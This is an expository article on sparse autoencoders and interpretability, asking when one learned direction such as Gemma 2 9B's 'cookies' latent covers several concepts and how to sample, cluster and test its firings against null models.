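# When One Learned Direction Should Be Read as Several Concepts

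## What a learned direction is and how it can cover several concepts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how that produces its output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer. Researchers often describe such a list using a few learned directions, each with a short English label. A label is useful only if the inputs associated with its direction share what it names, but sometimes those inputs fall into groups that each share something quite different.

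A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units, or latents, out of a large dictionary. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 23 of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model. Latent 52496 fires on "cookies" both in recipes and in text about browser storage and data tracking, and its automatic description mentions both contexts without separating them. Levinson trained a second SAE with a penalty on directions that are easy to build from shared parts, and it had one latent for the food sense and two others for the web sense. Neither SAE had fully converged, and a language model wrote the descriptions, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it. It is not an isolated case, however. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18 to 36% of active latents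 in SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, respond alike to different senses of the same word.

### Directions and superposition

An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually read it from the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds its result to. In Gemma 2 9B the vector has 3,584 entries, so each token's activation is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The dot product ⟨v, h⟩, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, gives how far an activation h extends along an arrow v of length one.

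Why should such arrows mean anything? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature of the input has its own direction and the activation is their weighted sum:

$$h(x) = \sum_j z_j(x)\, a_j$$

Here x is a token with its context, h(x) is its activation, z_j(x) is the amount of feature j in x, and a_j is the direction that stands for feature j. Most of the z_j are zero for any one input, since a sentence involves few of the things that a model can represent. The meaning of "amount" depends on the feature. For a property that comes in degrees, such as how positive a review is, a larger value can mean more of the property. An entity doesn't come in degrees, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats the value as roughly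 how much evidence the input gives for the entity, or how salient the entity is for predicting the next token.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false. The survey's counterexamples include the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. The weak form survives partly because it is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear representation tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

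A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 mutually perpendicular directions, but language has far more features. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored extra features along overlapping directions and filtered out much of the resulting noise with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero.

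Its price is interference. Suppose one reads off a feature with a vector p. Substituting the sum above gives

$$\langle p, h(x)\rangle = \sum_j z_j(x)\,\langle p, a_j\rangle$$

so the reading picks up every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to p. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room this takes. If at most k out of N features are active at once, then for a fixed error tolerance a number of dimensions proportional to k² log N suffices to read all of them linearly, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the dimension, as long as few are active together.

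The same sum shows two ways one direction could respond to both baking and browsers. It may overlap with two separate features, one for each topic. Or it may pick out a single feature that text on both topics shares, such as the word form "cookies", while other directions represent the word's meaning. A list of the inputs that activate the direction could look the same in both cases.

### The sparse autoencoder

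Nobody knows the a_j in advance, and an SAE is an attempt to find them from activations alone. The formulation in Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, comes, with slightly different symbols, to

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle w_i,\; h(x) - b\rangle + c_i\big)$$

$$\hat h(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. The vector w_i holds the encoder weights of latent i, the number c_i shifts its threshold, and the vector b centres the activations. The latent's activation is f_i(x), and the latent fires on x when f_i(x) is above zero. The second line is the decoder, where m is the number of latents, d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, and ĥ(x) is the reconstruction. Training keeps the squared distance between h and ĥ small and most of the f_i at zero. One way to keep them at zero is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i. Another,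 Top-K, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and zeroes the rest. Levinson used a variant that applies the limit across a batch of tokens, with an average of 100 active latents per token on Gemma.

Zhang and Wang stress the difference between a latent's encoder, which determines when the latent fires, and its decoder direction, which is the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction. Since a latent has only one decoder direction, latent 52496 contributes the same vector, scaled up or down, to a recipe and to a privacy notice. Any other difference between the two reconstructions must come from the other latents active on the same token. A search for sub-concepts that looked only at the latent's own activation value would miss this information.

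A direction by itself also doesn't specify a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that people interpret a latent through the examples that activate it most strongly, so they are interpreting a set of inputs. With a ReLU encoder, that set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can include two unrelated clusters and whatever lies between them, as long as both clusters fall on that side. With Top-K, the set can consist of several disconnected pieces, because a latent with a positive score still outputs zero wherever enough other latents score higher.

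### Probes and differences between class means

When a researcher already knows the concept, labelled examples can supply the direction. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a vector p and a bias from activations, so that ⟨p, h⟩ plus the bias comes out high for examples of the concept and low for the rest. Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" with such a probe, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that it separates true from false statements across diverse topics. A cheaper recipe subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

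$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

This is a difference-in-means direction. The smallest case is the gender direction that Elhage and colleagues mention, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman".

With these methods the label comes first, and several concepts can enter through the examples. Let a share q of the positive texts concern baking and the remainder browsers. Then

$$v = q\,(\mu_{\text{baking}} - \mu_{-}) + (1-q)\,(\mu_{\text{browser}} - \mu_{-})$$

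which is a blend whose proportions depend on what the researcher happened to collect. The choice of classes can also decide whether a probe works at all. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

Evaluations so far favour probes when the concept is known. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than those built on raw activations. They argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. Because these concepts aren't specified in advance, SAE latents have to be labelled afterwards.

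### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary of 65,536 latents is too large to read by hand, so language models write the labels. Zhang and Wang describe the standard pipeline, in which an explainer model receives a few texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a description. A judge model then uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour on held-out texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) sets two widely used tasks for the judge. In detection, the judge classifies whole passages as activating or not. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both results as an AUROC and finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in such scores, so comparing scores across pipelines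 is risky.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It needs no threshold, but a detector in use does, and then two further numbers matter:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{positives flagged}}{\text{all positives}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{negatives flagged}}{\text{all negatives}}$$

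All of these are averages over the cases in the test set, and an average can hide failure on a small group. For example, a "cookies" detector might be tested on a set whose positives are 90 texts about baking and 10 about browser cookies. Suppose the detector ranks every baking text above every negative but scores the browser texts no better than the negatives. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A threshold just below the baking texts' scores gives 90% recall with no false positives, but misses all the browser texts.

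A good label score also doesn't prove that a latent has a single meaning. One of Levinson's GPT-2 latents fires on "too" in the sense of excess ("too hot") and in the sense of "also" ("me too"). Its label covers only excess, but its fuzzing score was +0.727 on Levinson's scale, where 0 is chance and +1 is perfect. The two more specific latents that replaced it scored +0.681 and +0.174. Zhang and Wang give an extreme hypothetical of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation sample will probably contain neither. In that case, a judge that always predicts "does not fire" gives the label "Socrates" perfect accuracy.

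### Four readings of one direction

The inputs that activate a latent can share one concept, have separate meanings, vary continuously, or mix a general concept with its special cases. These differences are easier to see in a two-dimensional plot with one point for each of these inputs. The horizontal position is the latent's activation, and the vertical position is how far the input extends along another direction, ideally the one that spreads the inputs out most.

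When a direction covers one concept, its inputs form a single cloud, dense in the middle and thinner towards the edges. The inputs still differ, but the differences don't sort them into groups, so both halves need the same label wherever the cloud is split.

If the latent has separate meanings, the points form two clouds, one above the other, with few points between them. The cookies latent would then have recipes at the top and privacy notices at the bottom. The two clouds may well cover the same range of activations, in which case no activation threshold will separate them.

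Continuous variation looks like a band or an arc in which neighbouring points are similar but the two ends differ, as with a latent for times of day that runs from early morning to late night. These activations lie along a manifold, a curved low-dimensional shape like the circle of weekdays. Cutting the band in half gives two groups that differ on average, but the location of the cut is arbitrary.

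The last picture is a broad cloud with a dense cluster inside it. Points in the cluster also belong to the general concept, so the labels are nested and a text can have both. Zhang and colleagues found this relation between different latents of Gemma 2 2B, where latents for Reuters and CNN fall under a broader one for news media. Inside a single latent, it would appear as a news-media cloud with a Reuters cluster. Sometimes the cloud has a hole where the cluster should be, because a more specific latent activates on those cases instead. This failure is called feature absorption.

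Besides the latent's own direction, the sheet shows only one of thousands of others. It can hide a real gap if the vertical axis is badly chosen, or show a false one if the sample is small.

### Level of detail and the decision to split

A count of concepts means little without a stated level. "The word cookies" is one concept at the level of spelling but two at the level of meaning, the food and the browser data. A privacy lawyer would want to divide the browser sense again, into cookies that keep a user logged in and cookies that track the user across websites.

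The model's groupings may also not match any level of description that people normally use. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs of Gemma 2 2B for latents that match the first letter of a word. The set of tokens that activated the chosen latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of the SAE–letter pairs. Latents for "b" also activated on tokens such as getBean and listBox, which suggests a concept closer to "this letter near the start". Such a latent looks mixed when judged by first letters, but under the looser description it may represent a single concept that English has no word for.

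Dictionary size also affects the level of detail. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare an SAE to a limited vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might save words by coining "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own. In their theory, this difficulty pushes dictionaries towards a fixed set of basic features, and larger SAEs recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. Consistent with this, about 70% of the features in their 4K-latent SAEs had matches in every larger size up to 131K. If that holds generally, the level of detail is not purely the observer's choice. But the experiments used two text-embedding models and compared whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether a particular latent, such as 52496, is basic or a blend.

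Whether a latent has one concept also depends on how its parts relate. Levinson describes earlier work by Bussmann and colleagues that decomposed the decoder direction of an "Einstein" latent into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Einstein was all of these at once, so a text about him is an instance of every part, and the latent can still have one concept. Baked cookies and browser cookies, by contrast, are alternatives, since a given mention is normally one or the other.

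A workable rule is to split a direction when the grouping of its inputs is stronger than chance would produce, replicates on held-out data, and changes either what the model does or what a user must decide. The comparison with chance is necessary because a clustering method can return groups even when the data has none. For instance, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a feature several labels by sorting its strongly activating texts into k clusters and labelling each. The user sets k beforehand, so if k is three, the method returns three clusters even when the texts form a single round cloud. Replication guards against drawing a boundary whose position depends on one particular sample, which is a constant risk when the inputs form a continuous band.

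The condition about consequences is needed because a difference can be real without affecting anything that matters to the model or its users. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation contains some information from the claim that the model's later computation uses it. A successful probe supports only the first claim. British and American spellings might form two stable groups inside a latent, but one label is enough if the model treats them alike and nobody's decision depends on the difference. A user's needs can also justify a split on their own. For example, a company that tracks questions about online privacy has to separate browser cookies from recipes, regardless of what Gemma does with the distinction. A decision about whether to split a label applies only to a particular latent, model and body of text. If the text were all recipes, latent 52496 would seem to represent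 only baking.

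## Collecting the inputs on which a latent fires and choosing how to compare them

Any search for sub-concepts starts from a latent's activating set, the inputs or token positions on which it fires. Researchers work with a sample of this set, and the result depends heavily on how they draw the sample and how they measure similarity between examples. For latent 52496, the sample must include both recipes and web pages, and the similarity measure must make the difference between baking and browser data stand out from the other ways the texts differ.

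### Building the activating set

The inputs should come from text similar to the text on which the label will be used, and there should be a lot of it because many latents fire rarely. To obtain about 250 active latents per condition, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* sampled 300 latents for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, a larger open model. It counted a latent as active if its highest activation passed 0.1 in Pythia-160M or 100 in Apertus-8B, so a cutoff chosen for one model may not suit another.

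Duplicates should be removed before the model runs. The same cookie banner appears on thousands of websites, and its copies produce nearly identical activations, so a clustering method will return a tight group that reflects duplication. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, split their corpus into sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and deleted repeated sentences. Exact matching misses banners that differ only in the company's name, so removing passages that share most of their word sequences is also worthwhile.

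The next step is to set some documents aside for replication, before anyone looks at any firings. The split has to be by document, since passages from the same article share a subject and vocabulary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set, and computed its activation quartiles on the first set only. Anything else estimated from the data, such as an average activation or a similarity cutoff, should also be estimated without the held-out documents.

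Capping the number of examples per document, say at one or two, also keeps long documents from being overrepresented. A latent that fires on "cookies" might fire forty times in one long article on online privacy. Those firings share an author, a layout and a topic, so they are closer to one observation than to forty.

For each firing, the researcher should record the document, position, token, activation and preceding text. *Massive Activations* keeps up to 32 preceding tokens. Later text can help a human reader, but it can't have influenced the activation in a model that processes text from left to right. If a page opens with the word "Cookies", the model has no earlier text to indicate which kind is meant, so such cases are best marked as ambiguous.

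Many labelling pipelines sample only a latent's strongest firings, which works badly when one meaning dominates the top of the range. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that in such cases, descriptions written from top examples almost always recover only the dominant concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also found that descriptions written from top examples were concise and specific but less sensitive to weaker activations. Researchers at Anthropic had raised the possibility in 2023 that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations", as quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026).

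The remedy is to sample from the whole range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* takes ten examples from each tenth of the activation distribution. *Massive Activations* takes up to ten of the strongest plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues divide the activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, giving each a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}$$

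where n_b is the number of activations in its bin. A bin of 10,000 activations then supplies only about 1.6 times as many examples as a bin of 100, where unweighted sampling would make it 100 times as many. This brings in rare, strong firings, but it also distorts how common each meaning appears to be, so any estimate of frequency has to undo the weights.

A sample large enough for writing a label can be too small for finding groups. Taking five examples from each quartile gives 20, and a meaning that accounts for 5% of the firings has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 random draws. In 200 draws, about ten examples would have that meaning, which is still not many to cluster. Several hundred firings in each half of the data is a more realistic target.

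Weak firings are also useful for checking labels. Zhang and Wang show a judge model one weak, one medium and one strong example and ask it to rank them by strength using only the label. The judge got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation, against 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give 16.7%). The gap is small, but it suggests that the most heavily used latents should be checked this way too.

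The set should also include some tokens on which the latent does not fire. *Massive Activations* adds hard negatives, which are tokens where the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. For latent 52496, these might be words like "biscuits", and they would help show where its coverage ends.

### PRISM and the comparison of texts

The easiest way to compare examples is by their text. PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, does this with a sentence-embedding model, a network that maps passages with similar content to nearby vectors.

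PRISM runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the language model and averages the activation of a neuron or latent over each excerpt. It takes 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced steps through the top 1% of these averages. It then embeds the excerpts and groups them by k-means, with the number of clusters fixed at five. K-means places five centres, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short description of what they share.

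Two scores evaluate the result. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions, which have embeddings s₁ to s₅ and form ten pairs:

$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \cos(s_i, s_j)$$

Despite its name, a low value indicates more polysemanticity. For the description score, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit a description, and PRISM compares their activations with those of 1,000 random control texts. One version of the score is the AUC. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD, which expresses the gap in units of the control texts' standard deviation:

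$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Each feature has five descriptions, so PRISM reports both the best score and the average. On neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best AUC was 0.85 and the average was 0.65. To check that the descriptions reflected the clusters, the experimenters repeated the procedure with random sentences in place of the strongly activating ones, and the figures fell to 0.68 and 0.54. When they gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons, the figures were 0.65 and 0.52.

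These checks matter because the best of five scores would exceed 0.5 even if every description were useless. If the ten new texts had activations like the controls', the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five independent scores would average about 0.61. So 0.85 should be compared with 0.65 and 0.68 rather than 0.5. The difference is still substantial and supports the claim that PRISM's clusters carry information about neurons.

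The evidence for SAE latents is much weaker. The best of five descriptions reached an AUC of 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, while the averages were 0.51 and 0.43. A rival method that produces a single description scored 0.57 and 0.58 on the same two sets. Each set had only about 60 latents. The randomised checks covered only GPT-2 XL neurons, so these figures have no randomised baseline.

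Part of the problem may be the length of the text being compared. A latent might fire on only two of 512 tokens, so averaging dilutes the firing and the embedding mostly describes the other 510. The AUC formula as printed also gives no credit for ties, which will be common because a sparse latent often averages exactly zero on both a concept text and a control. Someone applying PRISM to latents would do better to embed a short window that ends at the firing token.

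For neurons, drawing excerpts from the whole top quarter gave the same AUC (0.85) as PRISM's restriction to the top 1%, so the restriction is less of a limitation than it looks. Excerpts from the bottom quarter gave an AUC of 0.69, about the same as random sentences. Weak firings are thus harder to describe, at least in neurons, so it makes sense to cluster and label them separately before mixing them with strong ones.

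A larger problem is that fixing k doesn't reveal how many concepts there are. PRISM relies on superfluous clusters receiving similar descriptions, which the polysemanticity score should then reflect. This worked well for one neuron, where almost all five descriptions mentioned units of time. But the score doesn't give the number of concepts. Suppose a latent has two meanings, baking and browsers, and descriptions have a similarity of 0.8 within a meaning and 0.3 across meanings. If k-means gives three clusters to baking and two to browsers, four pairs fall within a meaning and six across, so the score is 0.5. If it gives four clusters to baking and one to browsers, the score is 0.6. Five distinct concepts with a moderate similarity of 0.5 would also score 0.5. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* leaves the effect of varying k to future work.

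### The model's state at the firing token

Text embeddings come from a different model, which may separate things that the model under study treats alike. An obvious alternative is to cluster the model's own activation vectors at the tokens where the latent fires. One would normally remove the latent's own direction first, since otherwise a cluster might just consist of strong firings. Let u be that direction scaled to length one, and let μ be the average activation in the exploration documents. The remainder is

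$$r(x) = \big(h(x) - \mu\big) - \langle u,\; h(x) - \mu\rangle\, u$$

To remove differences in firing strength, the latent's encoder vector w_i is the better choice for u, because with a ReLU encoder the strength depends on h only through ⟨w_i, h⟩. Removing the decoder direction d_i leaves some of the strength behind whenever the two vectors differ. The projection also can't remove everything correlated with strength. If browser cookies activate the latent more strongly, the clusters will still differ in strength, as they should.

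Subtracting the mean μ changes cosine similarities but not ordinary distances. Zhang and Wang observe that a transformer's activations cluster around a dominant average direction, so without centring, almost any two tokens can have a high cosine similarity.

The remainder contains everything else the model represents at that token. This is useful because it includes the word's meaning, but it may also include the word's position, the sentence's grammar, the language and the document's topic. Only one of 3,584 dimensions has been removed, and the largest remaining differences may be unrelated to why the latent fired.

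The other latents active on the same token give a more readable version of this information, because each comes with a label. If S(x) is the set of latents active on token x, leaving out the one under study, then a common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(x, y) = \frac{|S(x) \cap S(y)|}{|S(x) \cup S(y)|}$$

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared 30,000 text snippets by the overlap of their active latents and often found coherent neighbourhoods, such as one of passages about political conferences. They then clustered everyday nouns and measured how well the clusters matched human categories such as "bird", using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance. The sets of active latents recovered the categories no better than the model's ordinary activations.

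They also found that putting one to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun typically switched off 20 to 60% of the latents that had been active on it, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. If two tokens of a noun each have 100 active latents and share 60, their Jaccard similarity is 60/140, or 0.43, even if the noun means the same in both. A difference in active latents is therefore weak evidence of a difference in meaning, and it matters which latents differ. For latent 52496, it would be informative if latents for sugar and ovens fired on one group of inputs and latents for websites fired on the other.

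### What causes the firing and what the firing changes

Much of what a model represents at a token has no bearing on whether a given latent fires. This suggests comparing examples by the causes of the firing. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for neurons in ResNets, a family of image classifiers. For each of the 100 images that most activate a neuron k, they estimated how much each neuron j in the layer below contributed, by multiplying its activation by the gradient:

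$$R_j = A_j\, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_j}$$

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2A₁ + 3A₂), where A₁ responds to fur and A₂ to winding lines. A dog with A₁ = 5 and A₂ = 0 produces an activation of 10, and a maze with A₁ = 0 and A₂ = 4 produces an activation of 12. The activations are close, but the contributions from A₁ and A₂ are (10, 0) for the dog and (0, 12) for the maze. One of the neurons Dreyer and colleagues studied responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and k-means with k = 2 separated them by their contributions.

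Across neurons, this produced better-separated groups than clustering the layer's activations, as judged by an independent image model. The activations also reflected content irrelevant to the neuron. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, two images could seem far apart because one contained a boat and the other an airplane. Text probably poses a similar problem, but the experiment covered only neurons in image models and their strongest examples.

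Golimblevskaia and colleagues extended the idea to language models with CircuitLens. They studied the units of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of one part of a layer instead of reconstructing its activations. For each firing, CircuitLens lists the earlier units and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contributed significantly. It compares these lists by Jaccard similarity and groups them with DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance.

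CircuitLens's clustering needs a distance, called eps, within which points count as neighbours. For a unit that fires on colour words, an eps of 0.8 gave a single cluster of colours and materials, often of clothing or containers. An eps of 0.7 gave one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers. The number of clusters also varied by layer, from an average of 1.05 per unit in layer 0 to 4.5 in layer 7, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that some clusters are sub-circuits of the same mechanism. A model can reach one meaning by several routes, for instance when "cookies" follows "bake" in one sentence and precedes a list of ingredients in another. Clustering by causes may separate these cases, so the groups still need to be checked for differences in meaning.

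The remaining option is to compare what the latent does to the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove one active latent in many contexts and record the change in the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. In the notation used for SAEs above, with L standing for the rest of the model, the change is

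$$\Delta_i(x) = L\big(\hat h(x) - f_i(x)\, d_i\big) - L\big(\hat h(x)\big)$$

Both terms start from the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the latent. The removed vector always points along d_i, so if the logit changes point in different directions, the difference must come from how later layers respond in each context.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to three SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, using latents that a benchmark had selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with at least eight usable contexts, only 25 had effects along one consistent direction, and 12 had effects that formed several stable directional groups. About 80% were diffuse or fitted none of the shapes in the analysis. These results don't show that latents with two meanings are rare, because all the prompts concerned cities, which were unlikely to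 bring out an unrelated second meaning, and there were at most 64 contexts per latent.

Downstream effects can also vary when the concept stays the same. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word raises the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, although its role is the same in both. Conversely, two meanings can have the same effect on the next token and differ only in their effects on later tokens. Effects are therefore more useful for testing a proposed grouping than for finding one.

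It is better to choose one space in advance than to try every option and keep the most striking picture. Five spaces with four settings each give twenty chances to find such a picture by luck, and null models, which show what a method finds in data without sub-concepts, have to account for that search. A second space can then serve as a check, and it should have different weaknesses from the first. Activations and active latents come from the same vector, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between, for example, activations and upstream causes.

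### Clusters of tokens, topics and formats

A cluster that is real and replicates perfectly may still group inputs by something other than meaning. Zhang and Wang point out that a single token plays many roles at once. "Socrates" in a syllogism is a particular word, a name, the subject of a premise and a capitalised word at the start of a sentence, and a latent or a clustering method may respond to any of these.

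Spelling is one source of confusion. The title of Ronge and colleagues' study refers to a latent for coffee that activates on coffins. The latent may be responding to the letters that both words share. If so, splitting its examples into drinks and burials would tell us little about what it detects, even though the groups would be neat and a language model could easily label them. Even with latent 52496, where the word is the same in both senses, capitalization could account for some of the separation, since "Cookie Policy" is a heading and recipes mostly mention cookies in lower case.

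Differences in topic are misleading mainly when inputs are compared by text embeddings. Suppose a latent fires on "therefore" when the word introduces a conclusion. Court rulings and mathematical proofs would form two clear clusters, although the word has the same function in both. But one of the units that Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined fired on words like "and", "our" and "the" in passages about anatomy. A label based on those words would miss the subject, though a label based on the subject would be just as wrong for a unit that represented grammatical words.

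Text format can produce clusters in any of these spaces. Recipes tend to be numbered lists and privacy notices tend to be long formal paragraphs, so a method that separates the two may be separating them only by layout. Hoang and colleagues similarly warn that their own groups could reflect the task, the prompt template or the token's position.

A simple first check is to compute the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and each property recorded for the firings, such as the token, its capitalisation, its position or the source website. A high value shows which property to hold constant, but the clusters may still differ in meaning, because meaning and format may go together in ordinary text. If the clusters match capitalisation, one can cluster only the lower-case examples and see whether the two groups still appear.

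When two properties nearly always occur together, filtering cannot separate them, so the researcher has to write new texts. For latent 52496, it would be enough to write recipes and privacy notices, each as both a numbered list and a formal paragraph. The researcher then assigns each new firing to the nearest existing cluster. The two recipes will fall in the same cluster if the clusters reflect meaning, whereas the two numbered lists will fall in the same cluster if the clusters reflect layout.

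## Testing whether a latent has any internal structure

K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, so two groups among the firings of latent 52496 are evidence of internal structure only if they are more distinct than the groups k-means would find in a latent with a single meaning. The usual test is to run the same analysis on comparable data that has no groups.

### Why clustering always returns clusters

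K-means searches for the k centres that make the total squared distance within clusters as small as possible:

$$W_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert r(x) - m_j \rVert^2$$

Here r(x) is the vector that represents input x, C_j is cluster j, and m_j is the average of that cluster. No outcome of this search means "there are no groups". W_k also keeps falling as k rises, because an extra centre brings some points closer to a centre, and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster. Many people plot W_k against k and look for an elbow, the value of k after which the curve flattens. But Li, Zeng and colleagues (2019) note in *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* that finding an elbow in real data is often subjective and difficult.

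A large fall in W_k can look convincing, so it helps to work out how large a fall to expect from a single group. Take inputs that differ along only one axis and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best way to cut them in two is at the mean. The points above zero then average √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the points below average −0.80. The total variance is the variance between these two averages plus the variance left inside the halves:

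$$1 = \frac{2}{\pi} + \Big(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\Big) \approx 0.64 + 0.36$$

The cut removes 64% of the variance even though the data has only one group. It would remove 81% from a mixture of two equally common bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart, and 75% from points spread evenly along an interval.

Activations have many axes, and the expected fall depends on the shape of the whole cloud. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, proved that for a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, the best two-way cut leaves this share of the variance:

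$$\frac{W_2}{W_1} = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The λ's are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, with λ₁ the largest. If the longest axis carries 10% of the variance, the cut removes 6.4%. If all 3,584 axes of Gemma 2 9B carried equal variance, the cut would remove about 0.02%. A 20% fall could therefore be striking for one latent and unremarkable for another, so no fixed cutoff will work for both.

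### Null models

A null model generates data that resemble a latent's firings but lack the structure being tested for. The researcher runs the entire procedure, including any search over settings, on many of these null data sets and counts how often the result matches the one from the real data.

The simplest null model is a Gaussian fitted to the mean and covariance of the real vectors. The researcher draws as many artificial points from it as there are real vectors. The artificial cloud has the same width, elongation and orientation as the real one but only one centre. This controls for the effect of elongation in the formula above.

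Real firings are unlikely to be Gaussian, however, because a latent fires only above a threshold. If firing strength follows the upper half of a bell curve, the best cut removes about 68% of its variance instead of 64%. In about 95% of samples of 500 firings from a whole bell curve, the best cut removes less than roughly 66%, so a test using that cutoff would usually label half-bell data as clustered even when it has no groups. Removing the latent's encoder direction, as the previous section suggested, doesn't fully solve this, because firings will also be somewhat skewed along any other direction correlated with firing strength.

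A Gaussian truncated at the firing threshold deals with the problem. One can build it by fitting each coordinate of r(x) as a linear function of firing strength, drawing new strengths from a Gaussian truncated at the threshold, and adding Gaussian noise with the covariance of the residuals to the linear predictions. Reusing the observed strengths also works and suits Top-K SAEs, which have no fixed threshold.

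Neither Gaussian accounts for the grouping already present in text. Code, recipes and legal notices occupy different parts of activation space, so almost any large set of tokens will show some clustering. To measure this, a researcher can draw random directions, set each one's threshold so that it fires on the same share of tokens as the latent, and cluster those firings too. A random direction may fire on a dozen unrelated topics, so this baseline shows how mixed an arbitrary direction is, not what a single concept looks like. A latent with two clear meanings could therefore be less clustered than most random directions and still warrant two labels.

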